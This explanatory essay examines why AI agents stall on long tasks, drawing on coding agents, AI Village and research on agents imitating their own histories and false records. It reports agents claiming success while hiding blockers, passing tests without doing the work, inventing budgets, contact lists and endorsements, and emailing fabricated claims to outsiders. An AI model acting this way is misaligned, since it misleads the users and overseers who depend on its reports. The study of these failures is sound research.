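### Tests, snapshots and text

Meiklejohn's bug ended after four tests were added to Claude's code. Each test put a concert into a real database, ran the feature and checked whether the concert's status changed. Every earlier version would have failed such a test before reaching users.

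This kind of evidence is the main advantage coding agents have over Pokémon players. A compiler, the program that translates code into a form a computer can run, rejects many mistakes and gives the line number. A test runs part of the program and compares the result with the expected one. A failing test is hard to explain away, unlike Claude's failed searches for a road past Mt. Moon.

A test often shows that something is broken without showing why, which leaves more room for a wrong diagnosis. An agent can then change the wrong line repeatedly. But it learns within minutes that the change didn't help, while Opus 4.5 could spend days in Silph Co. without any sign that its search was misguided.

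Version control programs such as Git save a snapshot of the project at each commit and can restore any earlier one, so a coding agent can undo a bad change with one command. A Pokémon player who resets a boulder cave with DIG, by contrast, has to redo the puzzles. Git's snapshots also show exactly what changed and when, regardless of what the agent wrote in its notes.

But the agent has to save the good version and later recognise that it was better. In Kim and colleagues' study, the agents that destroyed a correct patch never went back to it. Version control also doesn't stop anyone from reintroducing an old bug, as Claude did when it removed the emergency fix.

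Coding agents that work over several sessions often keep a progress file that lists finished and remaining work. This file can go stale, as Opus 4.5's notes about the mansion's doors did. Suppose an entry says the login page is finished, but a later change breaks the page. An agent that trusts the entry will build on broken code and may look for the resulting errors in the wrong place. It can avoid this by running the login tests before it starts work. In the mansion, Opus 4.5 had to walk to a door to check a note about it.

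Coding tasks, like Vending-Bench, are text-based, so a coding agent doesn't usually have to identify a switch from a few pixels, a common source of false beliefs in Pokémon. Agents in Vending-Bench still formed false beliefs from text alone.

Training may matter as much as any of this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, which AI companies have targeted. These subjects suit reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewarded for success, because a computer can check the answers. Models may therefore have learned to get unstuck in code by practising on many programming tasks. Comparing the same agent with and without access to tests would show how much the tests contribute.

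### Weak tests and vague goals

Tests only catch the mistakes they cover. In Meiklejohn's app, Claude had added a filter to stop clicks in comment forms from opening other pages. The filter also blocked every tap on an album in the search results, so nobody could create a post. The existing tests all passed because they checked the server's replies but didn't simulate clicks. After users complained, Claude found the cause in about 90 seconds, and removing one word from each of two files fixed the bug. Claude could have fixed it earlier, but nothing had prompted it to look.

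An agent can also pass a test without doing the work. According to Metavert, METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. A count of passed tests would include these runs as successes.

For other tasks, nobody can write a good test in advance. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tasks requiring judgement in METR's latest update. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

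Results from ordinary office work are similar. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios depend on extrapolating METR's figures to newer models, so they reflect the extrapolation as much as the agents' performance.

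These results show where tests stop protecting agents. An agent designing an evaluation gets no error message when its idea is bad, so it can keep polishing a hopeless draft, much as Claude Opus 4.8 kept emptying its online shop in MerchantBench. None of the results shows that the agents stalled, though, because an agent can also produce a useless evaluation quickly.

### A second model that reminds the first

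Meiklejohn complains that Claude has the right information but doesn't act on it. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, starts from the same problem and calls it "behavioral state decay". For example, an agent sees a command fail and later tries almost the same one, or it notes a requirement and then violates it while fixing something else. The information may still be in the context window, but it no longer affects what the agent does.

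Their remedy is a second model, the memory agent, which runs after every step of the working agent. It reads the task, the latest eight messages and its own store of memories. It updates the store, which holds facts about the task and a record of the working agent's attempts and their results. Then it either adds a short reminder to the working agent's next input or adds nothing. Its prompt discourages general advice, whereas Gemini's critic in Pokémon Blue wrote whole walkthroughs.

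Wu and colleagues tested the method on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents complete tasks on a command line, and on τ²-Bench, where they deal with simulated customers.

| Benchmark | Working agent | Success without reminders | Success with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 85 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 85 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
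| τ²-Bench, 278 conversations | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| τ²-Bench, 278 conversations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% |

On Terminal-Bench, the reminders helped Sonnet 4.5 complete seven more tasks and Opus 4.6 two more. The memory agent was always Opus 4.6, so a stronger model monitored Sonnet 4.5 at every step. The result for Opus 4.6, which received reminders from another instance of the same model, is a better test of the method, but a difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance.

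In the logs of one Terminal-Bench task, the working agent's attempts to edit a file kept failing. The memory agent tracked these failures and later pointed out a workaround. In a τ²-Bench conversation, a customer claimed to have Gold status with an airline, but the airline's records showed an ordinary membership. The agent believed the customer and paid compensation when it ran without the memory agent's reminders, but relied on the records when it received them.

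More information didn't always help. Across the three types of customer service in τ²-Bench, Sonnet 4.5 averaged 64.3% as the working agent when it got selected reminders, 61.5% when it saw the entire memory store at every step, and 57.5% with no memory agent. A rules file of more than 500 lines is more like the entire store, because Claude has to apply it without anyone pointing to the relevant line. But the gap between the two forms of memory is small, and Wu and colleagues didn't test such a file.

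The memory agent also made mistakes, sometimes stating a guess too confidently or raising an unnecessary concern that led the working agent to make extra checks. When the researchers used a smaller Qwen model as the memory agent, results on a set of command-line tasks got slightly worse until they trained it for the job. After training, it helped a larger Qwen model complete about three more of the 85 Terminal-Bench tasks.

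### Obstacles left out of the report

A user who delegates a long task usually reads the agent's final message rather than its log. Claude twice failed to take screenshots of Meiklejohn's app for the App Store. Both times, it moved on to the next step and reported success, and Meiklejohn discovered the failures only by reading the output.

Newer models still have this habit. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". On most other alignment tests, the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) isn't reassured by those scores, because he expects such tests to become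 more misleading as models improve.

OpenAI also reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, make the omissions substantially rarer. That suggests the models can often identify what blocked them and report it if prompted.

If an agent doesn't report an obstacle, the user may not notice that it has stalled. Suppose an agent can't find the sales data for an analysis, builds the charts from placeholder numbers and reports that the analysis is finished. The user believes the report and assigns the next task, which depends on the missing data. On the Pokémon streams, viewers could see that Claude was still in Mt. Moon regardless of what it wrote in its notes. A software user needs a similar check that doesn't depend on the agent's report, such as a test that fails if the sales file is missing.

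## AI Village: agents with open goals on real computers

In AI Village, language models from competing companies each get a computer and an open goal, such as raising money or organising an event. AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI can do, has run the project every weekday since April 2025. It makes the agents' screens, messages and memories public, so outsiders can compare what the agents report with what they did. The project is the closest equivalent outside games to Claude's Pokémon stream, except that the agents share a group chat, so one agent's mistake can end up in another's notes.

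### Forty actions, then a note

Each agent has its own Linux computer, internet access and a Google account. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the harness sends the agent a screenshot, and the agent chooses whether to click, type, run a command or send a chat message. Every 40 actions, the harness prompts the agent to write down what to keep. The harness then adds this entry to the end of the agent's memory and clears the rest of the history.

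When the memory gets too long, the agent has to rewrite it, and the harness rejects a version that is drastically shorter. Details and mistakes can therefore both last longer than in Hu's Pokémon harness, where each summary replaced the last. The memory also carries over from one goal to the next. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* quotes Claude Opus 4.5 as writing that its memory "preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle".

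The project started with four agents running two hours a day. By the time Kozobarich wrote about it in 2026, it had 27 agents running eight hours a day. At first, viewers could write in the chat, where they helped agents out of trouble, sent them on errands and sometimes trolled them. AI Digest stopped letting viewers write there in the summer of 2025. By June 2026, the staff typically sent a new goal on Monday and one to four more messages during the week, and agents needed permission to contact strangers. The earliest results therefore involved far more human help than the later ones.

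### A contact list that never existed

In May 2025, the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. OpenAI's o3 took charge of finding a venue and, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, invented a budget, a phone and a contact list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet negotiated with one venue before learning that it cost $7,500, which was more than the invented budget. Over 26 days, o3, Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 sent a total of eight e-mails to venues. The staff finally told the agents to pick a park.

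Then o3 mentioned a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one with "93" in its name. The empty file made it look as if the list had existed and been lost. The other agents recorded the list in their memories, and all four searched for it for four days, although several viewers told them it had never existed. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk.

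AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) has the agents already discussing the list on 3 June. The *Recap* puts its invention after the choice of park, which the log dates to 10 June. On 13 June, a staff member told the agents that one of them had hallucinated lost sign-ups and that "you all recorded it to your memory". The later start fits the four days better. At two hours a day, it also fits the estimate of more than eight lost hours in Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*

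Three days later, with the event approaching and nobody seeming to be coming, Opus opened the real sign-up form and found eight replies. On 18 June, 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco. Opus could have found useful evidence earlier with one check, as Claude 3.5 Haiku could have with its missing delivery in Vending-Bench.

In Pokémon Blue, Gemini's belief in the TEA was hard to remove because its goals and summaries both repeated it. The contact list was in four agents' memories as well as the chat, so if Opus had deleted it from its own notes, the next message from o3 could have put it back. The agents' agreement also looked like confirmation from several sources, although everything came from o3. The critic on Gemini's stream had likewise looked like a second source without being one.

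The staff's message went to all the agents at once, but so had the viewers' earlier corrections, so reaching everyone wasn't enough. Even the staff can fail to persuade the agents. Kozobarich describes agents that spent a day searching for a hallucinated document, then interpreted a human's correction as gaslighting. Their logs were evidence only that they had searched. An agent later wrote a history of the Village that said they had been right to trust their shared experience over the authorities.

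### Misclicks and a plea for help

On 26 June 2025, the agents began their next goal, to run the most profitable merchandise store. Gemini 2.5 Pro soon had trouble with its computer. It blamed Firefox for blocking a form and the print service Printful for a button that didn't respond. Later it reported that its files were inaccessible and that a paint program kept opening by itself.

The staff found that most of these "bugs" were Gemini clicking in the wrong place or filling in fields incorrectly, although its terminal did have a fault at one point. According to Tekofsky, Gemini recorded the supposed bugs in its memory, so it expected the next misclick to be a bug too. Because of these notes, it had no reason to try clicking more carefully, which could have fixed the problem.

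On 9 July, Gemini published an article titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI". It had already e-mailed the help desk and ignored the reply. The next day, the staff worked out that Gemini was misusing the tool that locates items on the screen, and they restarted its computer. Gemini uploaded its T-shirt about a day later and finished with four orders and a profit of $22, compared with $126 for Claude Opus 4.

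Accounts written by models exaggerate this stall. Gemini writes in *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* that it had only a day left after the restart, but an editor's note says the T-shirt was listed with five days left. A machine-written summary in the project's timeline claims that Gemini never listed a product.

Tekofsky reports that Gemini's claims led other agents to doubt their own computers. In *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, two regular viewers, Kozobarich and Horwitz, describe seeing the usually steady Claude agents give up on tasks they could do because they had become convinced that the environment was broken. Kozobarich and Horwitz think a technical-sounding name for a bug made the claim more persuasive.

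In September 2025, a staff member told agents in a debate tournament to assume that most bugs were their own mistakes. AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges* reports that the agents instead abandoned the debates to catalogue bugs and couldn't reproduce 48% of the bugs they tested. Later that month, the staff asked the agents to help one another with recurring problems. In AI Digest's *Give each other therapy*, o3 accurately says it blames the platform instead of trying simpler checks.

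The habit continued even after it was known. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) recounts that in December, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the newer Gemini 3 Pro compiled an "Atlas of Friction" about faults in their computers. After another correction from the staff, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its memory that its whole framework had been wrong. Gemini 3 Pro asked a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs. When the volunteer couldn't, it recorded that it had disproved the bugs itself. Its note was right about the bugs but left out the staff's correction, so it didn't show that someone else had noticed the mistake.

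### Fifteen agents against one belief

By June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had spent weeks convinced that an adversary was sabotaging its computer. It could fit almost any result into this theory. When a web search worked, it concluded that its wording had got past the adversary's filter, and it would presumably have taken a failed search as evidence of the filter too.

On 22 June, the staff asked all the other agents to help. Fifteen models gathered in one chat room, according to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026). Several urged Gemini to try two simple commands before changing its firewall. One fetched a web page and the other simulated installing a program. Both worked, and Gemini formally withdrew its theory.

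AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that Gemini recovered in nine minutes and that its memory still contained the correction a week later. The other agents had persuaded Gemini to run a test whose result it couldn't easily explain away, rather than simply outvoting it. This time no other agent seems to have adopted the false belief, perhaps because many were newer models. But the staff had also told them that Gemini was struggling and asked them to stay true to what they considered real.

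Gemini accepted ordinary goals again but did no better at them, and it now blamed its failures on bugs instead of an adversary. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, updated in November 2026, says the retraction "didn't hold for long" and that the model still blames its tools before checking them. A note can correct one theory, but Gemini kept misclicking, so it kept having new errors to explain.

### When the correction is wrong

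Agents can also talk each other out of true beliefs. In *The best lack all conviction*, Davis (2025) reconstructs an example from 27 November 2025, when the agents' goal was to write blogs. Claude Opus 4.5 had answered a comment from Davis about whether agents like it are too gullible, and told the group it had done so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought the comment was on its own blog, found nothing there and announced at 10:54 that the comment didn't appear to exist.

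By 10:58, Opus had pointed out that the comment would be on its own blog, which explained everything Sonnet had seen. Opus still checked. Substack, the blogging site, opened an empty reply box instead of showing the existing replies. Opus had no memory of writing its reply and took the empty box as proof that it had hallucinated it. It posted another reply, saw that there were now two, and still published an essay claiming that it had hallucinated the first. A reader corrected it, and at 12:01 Opus told the group that the first reply had been real.

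Opus was right to check, but Sonnet's report influenced how Opus read an ambiguous screen. A rule that agents should trust their colleagues' corrections would have helped Gemini in June but hurt Opus here. Both agents needed evidence from outside the conversation, and Opus would have found it sooner by opening the post's main page.

The agents also passed false claims to outsiders. During an October 2025 goal to reduce poverty, they built a website that helps people find benefits they qualify for, and offered it to charities. Heifer International replied with a polite, probably automated rejection. According to Kozobarich, the agents treated the reply as a sign of approval and made a note in memory to mention it in future messages. They eventually told people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. Tekofsky says the Claude agents tried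 to send about 300 e-mails during this goal and a later one, most of them containing invented claims. Only dozens reached anyone, because the agents had made up many of the addresses.

### Work about the work

The timeline published by AI Digest contains many goals on which the agents stayed busy without making much progress:

| Goal in 2025 | What took up the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity, April to May | Coordination documents, e-mail forms and file sharing | $1,984 raised in 38 days |
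| Design a benchmark and take it, from July | Two weeks of documents about the benchmark | The agents started testing after the staff told them to |
| Finish as many games as possible, August | o3 searched for a spreadsheet all week | Other agents finished a few games |
| Run an experiment on people, September | Planning, recruitment and supposed bugs | 39 of 126 planned responses, and no experimental conditions |

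Some of this is a familiar failure to change strategy. AI Digest's *o3* describes dozens of sessions in August in which o3 kept trying to scroll through a spreadsheet's version history, even though the list kept snapping back.

The documents are harder to classify, because a benchmark needs a plan and each addition to it may be reasonable. Kozobarich describes a scavenger hunt that grew within five minutes to include buried time capsules, environmental sensors and a data dashboard. The agents praised one another's additions, and none of them asked whether they could carry them out. The original goal stayed in their prompts, but making documents gave them visible results sooner than finding participants would have.

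Agents can also end up helping a colleague instead of working on the task. During the blogging goal in November, several agents joined o3 in trying to repair an automated workflow left over from the poverty project. AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025) reports that this went on for nine days, with more than 17 failed runs, partly because o3 had been editing a duplicate of the file and its changes never reached the real project.

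The agents then noticed that they saw different versions of the project and concluded that they were in "divergent realities". Copies of a Git project normally differ until someone synchronises them, which may explain much of the mismatch. Unlike the contact list, the broken workflow did exist, but it had nothing to do with blogging. Opus 4.5, which joined near the end, mostly kept answering its readers.

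### What the newer models changed

Tekofsky found large improvements by the end of 2025. Unlike o3, GPT-5.2 had not abandoned goals to work on spreadsheets or made up resources. Opus 4.5 played 15 matches in a chess tournament and made 18 exhibits for a digital museum, while 3.7 Sonnet did eight of each. These figures measure output rather than time spent stalled, but an agent that was often stuck could hardly have kept up that pace. The newer agents stayed on task longer, but they often became less effective after doing the most obvious work.

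Tekofsky also credits Gemini 3 Pro with persisting through setbacks without distress. Because a model can stay calm while holding a false belief, this is consistent with Gemini 3 Pro's part in the "Atlas of Friction".

AI Digest reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. Agents also often made false claims without expressing that intention, and o3 habitually filled gaps with placeholder data, then later treated the data as real.

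The agents were still doing work about the work in 2026. That spring, they raised money for Doctors Without Borders and worried that people wouldn't trust a campaign run by AI. Kozobarich reports that they put more effort into ways of verifying the campaign than into reaching donors. By day 367 of the project, in early April, they had raised $65 from two donors, according to Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026). That total was interim, and the agents had rules against contacting strangers, whereas in 2025 they could appeal directly to viewers in the chat. The difference between the two years' totals therefore doesn't show that newer models are worse at fundraising.

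In June 2026, agents took part in a three-hour live event in San Francisco with 15 attendees. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* recounts that other agents in a separate chat room meanwhile produced 253 web pages documenting the event minute by minute.

### A stall or slow work?

Most goals in the Village have no clear marker of progress like a gym badge. An agent that writes plans for two weeks may be preparing or stalling, and a sale or sign-up can come long after the work that led to it. Agents also have trouble telling when they are finished. Kozobarich saw Sonnet 4.5 promise to make progress and then quit 80 minutes early.

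An open goal also gives an agent more ways to make progress. Claude could do little in Silph Co. without the Card Key, but a Village agent that can't open one website can usually try another. This may be why 3.7 Sonnet, which got lost for days in Mt. Moon, worked reliably in the Village and raised most of the charity money in 2025.

The evidence comes mainly from selected incidents. Models wrote many of the log summaries, and each model normally has a single instance with its own history. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh Gemini would also have blamed bugs or whether its early notes led it to do so. Nobody can tell from a single run, but the staff could test it by giving one copy of Gemini its old memory and another an empty one, then assigning both the same store.

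In a few comparisons run by AI Digest, single agents usually did about as well on a Village goal as the whole group, so the extra agents seem to hinder about as much as they help. The group did have an advantage in the games contest, where the same habit of copying that spread the contact list got agents out of a poor choice. Agents that shared their results switched to games that others were winning, while agents without the chat stayed with the first game they found.

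Clumsy screen control explains some of the stalls, especially with the early models. The staff also told the Gemini agents to look up an item's position before clicking it. DeepSeek-V3.2, which can't process images, used only typed commands and managed fairly well, so a different interface might have prevented some stalls. A more elaborate general-purpose harness made less difference. Binksmith reports that over four months, a second copy of Opus 4.5 running in a harness based on Claude Code seemed about as competent as the first.

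## Controlled tests of why agents repeat themselves

Comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without its old notes would be slow in AI Village, but researchers can run such comparisons hundreds of times on a small task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that requires no exploration or planning.

### A running sum

In a test by Sinha and colleagues, a model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. Each turn, it receives a word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. Since the model is given the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (the words), it only has to carry out the steps. The researchers first tested Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 models, which had to answer without reasoning beforehand.

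All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. The models could look up numbers or add them almost perfectly when that was their only task, but they had trouble when they also had to keep a running total.

The models also got worse at individual turns as the run went on, which could be due to the growing length of the input or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with a history in which a chosen share of the answers was wrong, then measured how often the model updated the total correctly at turn 100. An update counted as correct if the model added the right number, even to a wrong total.

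Accuracy was lower than on the first turn even when all the earlier answers in the history were correct, which is an effect of length. It fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, which the researchers call self-conditioning. In training, a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another one.

Larger models stayed accurate over more turns. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But they still lost accuracy when the history contained errors, so size alone didn't prevent self-conditioning.

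Training models to reason kept earlier mistakes from lowering their later accuracy. With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a flawless one. Prompting Gemma models to think step by step didn't have this effect. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the task right rather than for continuing the text plausibly. The harness also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

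In this task, a model can ignore its earlier answers and add up the numbers again, because every word it has received is still in the context. Claude didn't have that option in Mt. Moon, where it had little to rely on except its own notes.

### Does reasoning solve it?

Reasoning protected models less well in *Contextual Drag* (2026). Cheng, Zhu and colleagues gave 11 reasoning models hard problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, along with one or two wrong solutions. The models were told to check each solution before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On one set of competition problems, OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 52% to 18% after seeing one wrong solution.

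Telling the models that the solution was wrong didn't restore their accuracy. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, their new attempts resembled the wrong solution in structure but didn't copy it.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were much less affected. They lost at most about six points and sometimes none, although Cheng and colleagues tested them only on mathematics. The two experiments also differed in what the models could imitate, since the history contained only answers in the sum task but entire solutions here. A hard problem is also more difficult to redo from scratch than a sum.

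Unlike the previous two experiments, *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent acting in a changing environment, the text game ALFWorld, where it does household chores. Qwen3-8B, a small model, succeeded in 40.1% of runs that had no failed actions, but in only 6.7% of runs where failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Harder chores also cause more failed actions, so this gap doesn't show that the record of failures lowered the success rate.

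The researchers therefore interrupted runs and inserted failed actions into the history, without changing the household or the number of actions left. In other copies of the same runs, they inserted neutral text of the same length.

| Turns inserted | Change in success with failed actions | Change in success with neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.3 to −4.7 points | −0.9 to −2.3 points |
| 2 | −5.7 to −6.0 points | −3.0 to −3.8 points |
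| 3 | −8.2 to −8.8 points | −5.6 to −5.9 points |

The failures lowered performance by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than the neutral text did. With three inserted turns, about two thirds of the loss came from the extra text alone. A record of failure therefore harms this model's performance, but a few failures have a small effect compared with the 33-point gap in the finished runs.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models became more likely to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail, and more so after two or three failures. An error message that quoted the failed call roughly doubled the probability of a repeat, perhaps because the model then had two examples to copy.

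In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that agents in identical situations imitated their earlier replies more strongly when the history was longer. This fits the anecdotal report that Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated old actions once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens.

Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably prevent loops either. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents trained this way still repeated invalid actions. Penalising actions that brought no new information reduced the problem, though mostly in tests of smaller models. When an agent repeats an action and later finds a better one, *DeLoop* (2026) trains it to prefer the better one.

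### A false record of finished work

If failures in the history do harm, deleting them may help. In ALFWorld, removing one failed turn raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, but those failed actions had changed nothing in the household. When a mistake has had consequences, an agent may need the record of it to repair them.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this with two much newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The task was to fill gaps in a plan, such as a missing meal or venue. They saved the state at 319 moments when an agent had entered a wrong value. They then edited the history, restored the saved state and let one of the two models continue.

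After a truthful note that named the mistake and gave the right value, the models got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% after a note with no useful information. When the history was edited to show falsely that the agent had already entered the right value, they got 44% right, compared with 50% with the unedited history. The right value was visible in both the truthful note and the edited history, so the harm probably came from the false record that the work was done.

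Claude's note that it had crossed Mt. Moon was the same kind of claim. Such records also arise without tampering. Agents declared 1,074 tasks finished in the runs from which Pakhomov and colleagues drew their saved states. In 393 of these tasks, the plan contained a wrong value whose entry was confirmed in the log.

A second experiment used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. When a change to a database hadn't taken effect, models completed 28% of tasks if a message reported success, compared with 45% if it reported failure. Reasoning models from 2026 therefore still act on a false record, at least when it looks like the software's own confirmation.

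### Hidden rules and early commitments

Agents on the Pokémon streams also had to find out how things work, which the sum task doesn't require. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraHorizon*, tested this in three environments with hidden rules:

- In a grid of letters, the agent works out what each letter does to its score or energy. One letter, for example, adds two points if the number of steps so far is divisible by three and otherwise subtracts one.
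- In a sequence puzzle, the agent enters pairs of letter strings and infers the five rules that transform them.
- In an alien genetics laboratory, the agent breeds creatures with three copies of each gene and describes how they inherit their traits.

Another model, DeepSeek-R1, scored the agents' final answers out of 100. The best model averaged 14.33, compared with 26.52 for 33 human participants.

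Luo and colleagues attribute many of the failures to "in-context locking", in which an agent sticks to its first assumptions and tries only minor variations. In one genetics run, DeepSeek-V3 spent dozens of steps crossing a blue creature with a white one, listing the offspring, writing a note and choosing another blue and white pair. It kept writing, in nearly identical notes, that the results "confirm incomplete dominance or co-dominance". Blue is actually completely dominant, but a blue parent can carry a hidden gene for white. The results fitted both explanations, so repeating the cross couldn't reveal the mistake.

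The statistical evidence for locking is weaker than this example. It rests on token entropy, which is low when a model strongly favours a few of the possible next words. In GLM-4.5, median entropy fell as the runs went on, then rose slightly near the end.

But entropy should also fall when an agent correctly works out a rule, or when its messages settle into a fixed format. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that models became more confident after seeing answers in their context, even when those answers were wrong. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated a mistake already in the context. Falling entropy is therefore consistent with both locking and learning. Comparing successful and failed runs would be more informative.

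The researchers also varied the number of letters with hidden rules in the grid. GLM-4.5's score fell from 34.4% of the maximum with one rule to 5.62% with five, which they take as evidence that long tasks are the main difficulty. However, the maximum rises with each added rule. These scores mean that the agent found an average of 0.34 rules when there was one, and about 0.28 whether there were two, three, four or five. This drop is small, so the result may mainly show that the agent was bad at finding rules.

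Giving the agent more steps didn't reliably help. The agent did better when the harness cleared the history as the context window filled up and told it to reread its notes. Clearing the history could have helped by removing old behaviour to imitate or by shortening the input.

### What 47 failed runs had in common

*OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also hid the rules, then ran the same tasks with the rules supplied. Comparing the two conditions shows whether a model fails to discover a rule or to apply it.

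| Task | Humans | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro, given the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on lights that depend on one another | 81.7% | 44.2% | 100% |
| Install software packages that conflict | 77.5% | 65.8% | 96.7% |
| Trade shares (profit) | 92.6% | 67.7% | 135.5% |
| Run a power grid | 25.0% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Gemini could apply the rules for the lights and only had trouble finding them. Suppose a lamp works only when a second lamp is on and a third is off. If the third is already off, Gemini might switch on the second, see the first one work and conclude that only the second matters. That wouldn't explain why the same action failed later, when the third was on. Having the rules didn't help with the power grid, but the drop from 30.0% to 16.7% could be chance, because the test had only 30 tasks.

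Xu and colleagues read 47 of Gemini 3 Pro's failed runs and labelled the problems by hand. They found poor exploration in 38 runs, memory problems in 27, repetition of invalid actions in 13 and poor planning in two. A run could have several labels, and at least 18 runs had both exploration and memory problems. The labels don't show which came first. An agent may explore badly because it has forgotten its earlier results, or it may lose track of a useful result after running dozens of pointless tests.

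As in the sum task, the harness removed earlier reasoning from the history and kept only actions and results. Gemini 3 Pro still repeated invalid actions in more than a quarter of the failed runs, so removing old reasoning doesn't reliably prevent loops.

The researchers also varied how much history Gemini saw while installing packages. It succeeded in 70.8% of runs with 50 turns of history, 76.7% with 100, 70.0% with 150 and 65.8% with 200. This resembles the Vending-Bench test in which GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window. But runs were limited to 120 steps, so if a turn is one step, the 150-turn and 200-turn settings were identical and the four-point difference between them is chance. In that case, the advantage of 100 turns is not much larger than the noise.

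### How long a false note lasts

Rechecking notes matters so much in a long run because even a very reliable agent is likely to make an error somewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 99.9% chance of getting each step right. Its chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%.

Now suppose that one in ten errors ends up in the notes, so the agent writes a false note about every 10,000 steps. In each 100-step cycle, the agent has a fixed chance of rechecking the note and correcting it. The average wait for a correction, in cycles, is one divided by that chance. If the chance is 1%, the average wait is 100 cycles, or 10,000 steps.

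| Chance of a recheck per cycle | Average life of a false note | Share of the run with a false note |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 steps | 50% |
| 10% | 1,000 steps | 9% |

The last column assumes that the agent has at most one false note at a time. The agent makes mistakes at the same rate in both rows, but in the first row it spends half the run with a false note.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet believed for about 44 hours that it had crossed Mt. Moon, which is roughly 10,000 actions at its earlier pace of 235 an hour. One case can't establish how often Claude rechecked its notes, but the example with a 1% chance is plausible.

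Real runs break the assumptions. The 37% figure requires errors to be independent, but self-conditioning makes another error more likely after the first. The chance of a recheck also changes, and may fall once a note includes the word "confirmed" or rise when a critic detects a loop.

The calculation's most important assumption is that every check succeeds. But DeepSeek-V3 kept running experiments that couldn't expose its mistake, and Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage before the goods had arrived. If half of all checks fail, a false note lasts twice as long on average. It would last even longer if the claim were also copied elsewhere, as with Gemini's TEA.

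### Telling the explanations apart

The explanation that agents imitate their own history has the strongest experimental support, because several teams changed the history and measured the effect. But the effect was small in ALFWorld and for the best models in *Contextual Drag*, so imitation seems more likely to prolong a stall than to cause one on its own.

The evidence on untested notes is more relevant to current agents because false records misled two models from 2026. But the researchers wrote those records themselves, so the experiments show how much harm false records do, not how often agents write them.

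Early commitment describes many of the logs well, but the falling entropy in GLM-4.5 is weak evidence for it. Missing skill completely explains some stalls. Gemini 3 Pro solved every light puzzle once it knew the rules, so its weakness there was discovering them. But missing skill can't explain the coding runs in which an agent wrote a correct fix and then destroyed it.

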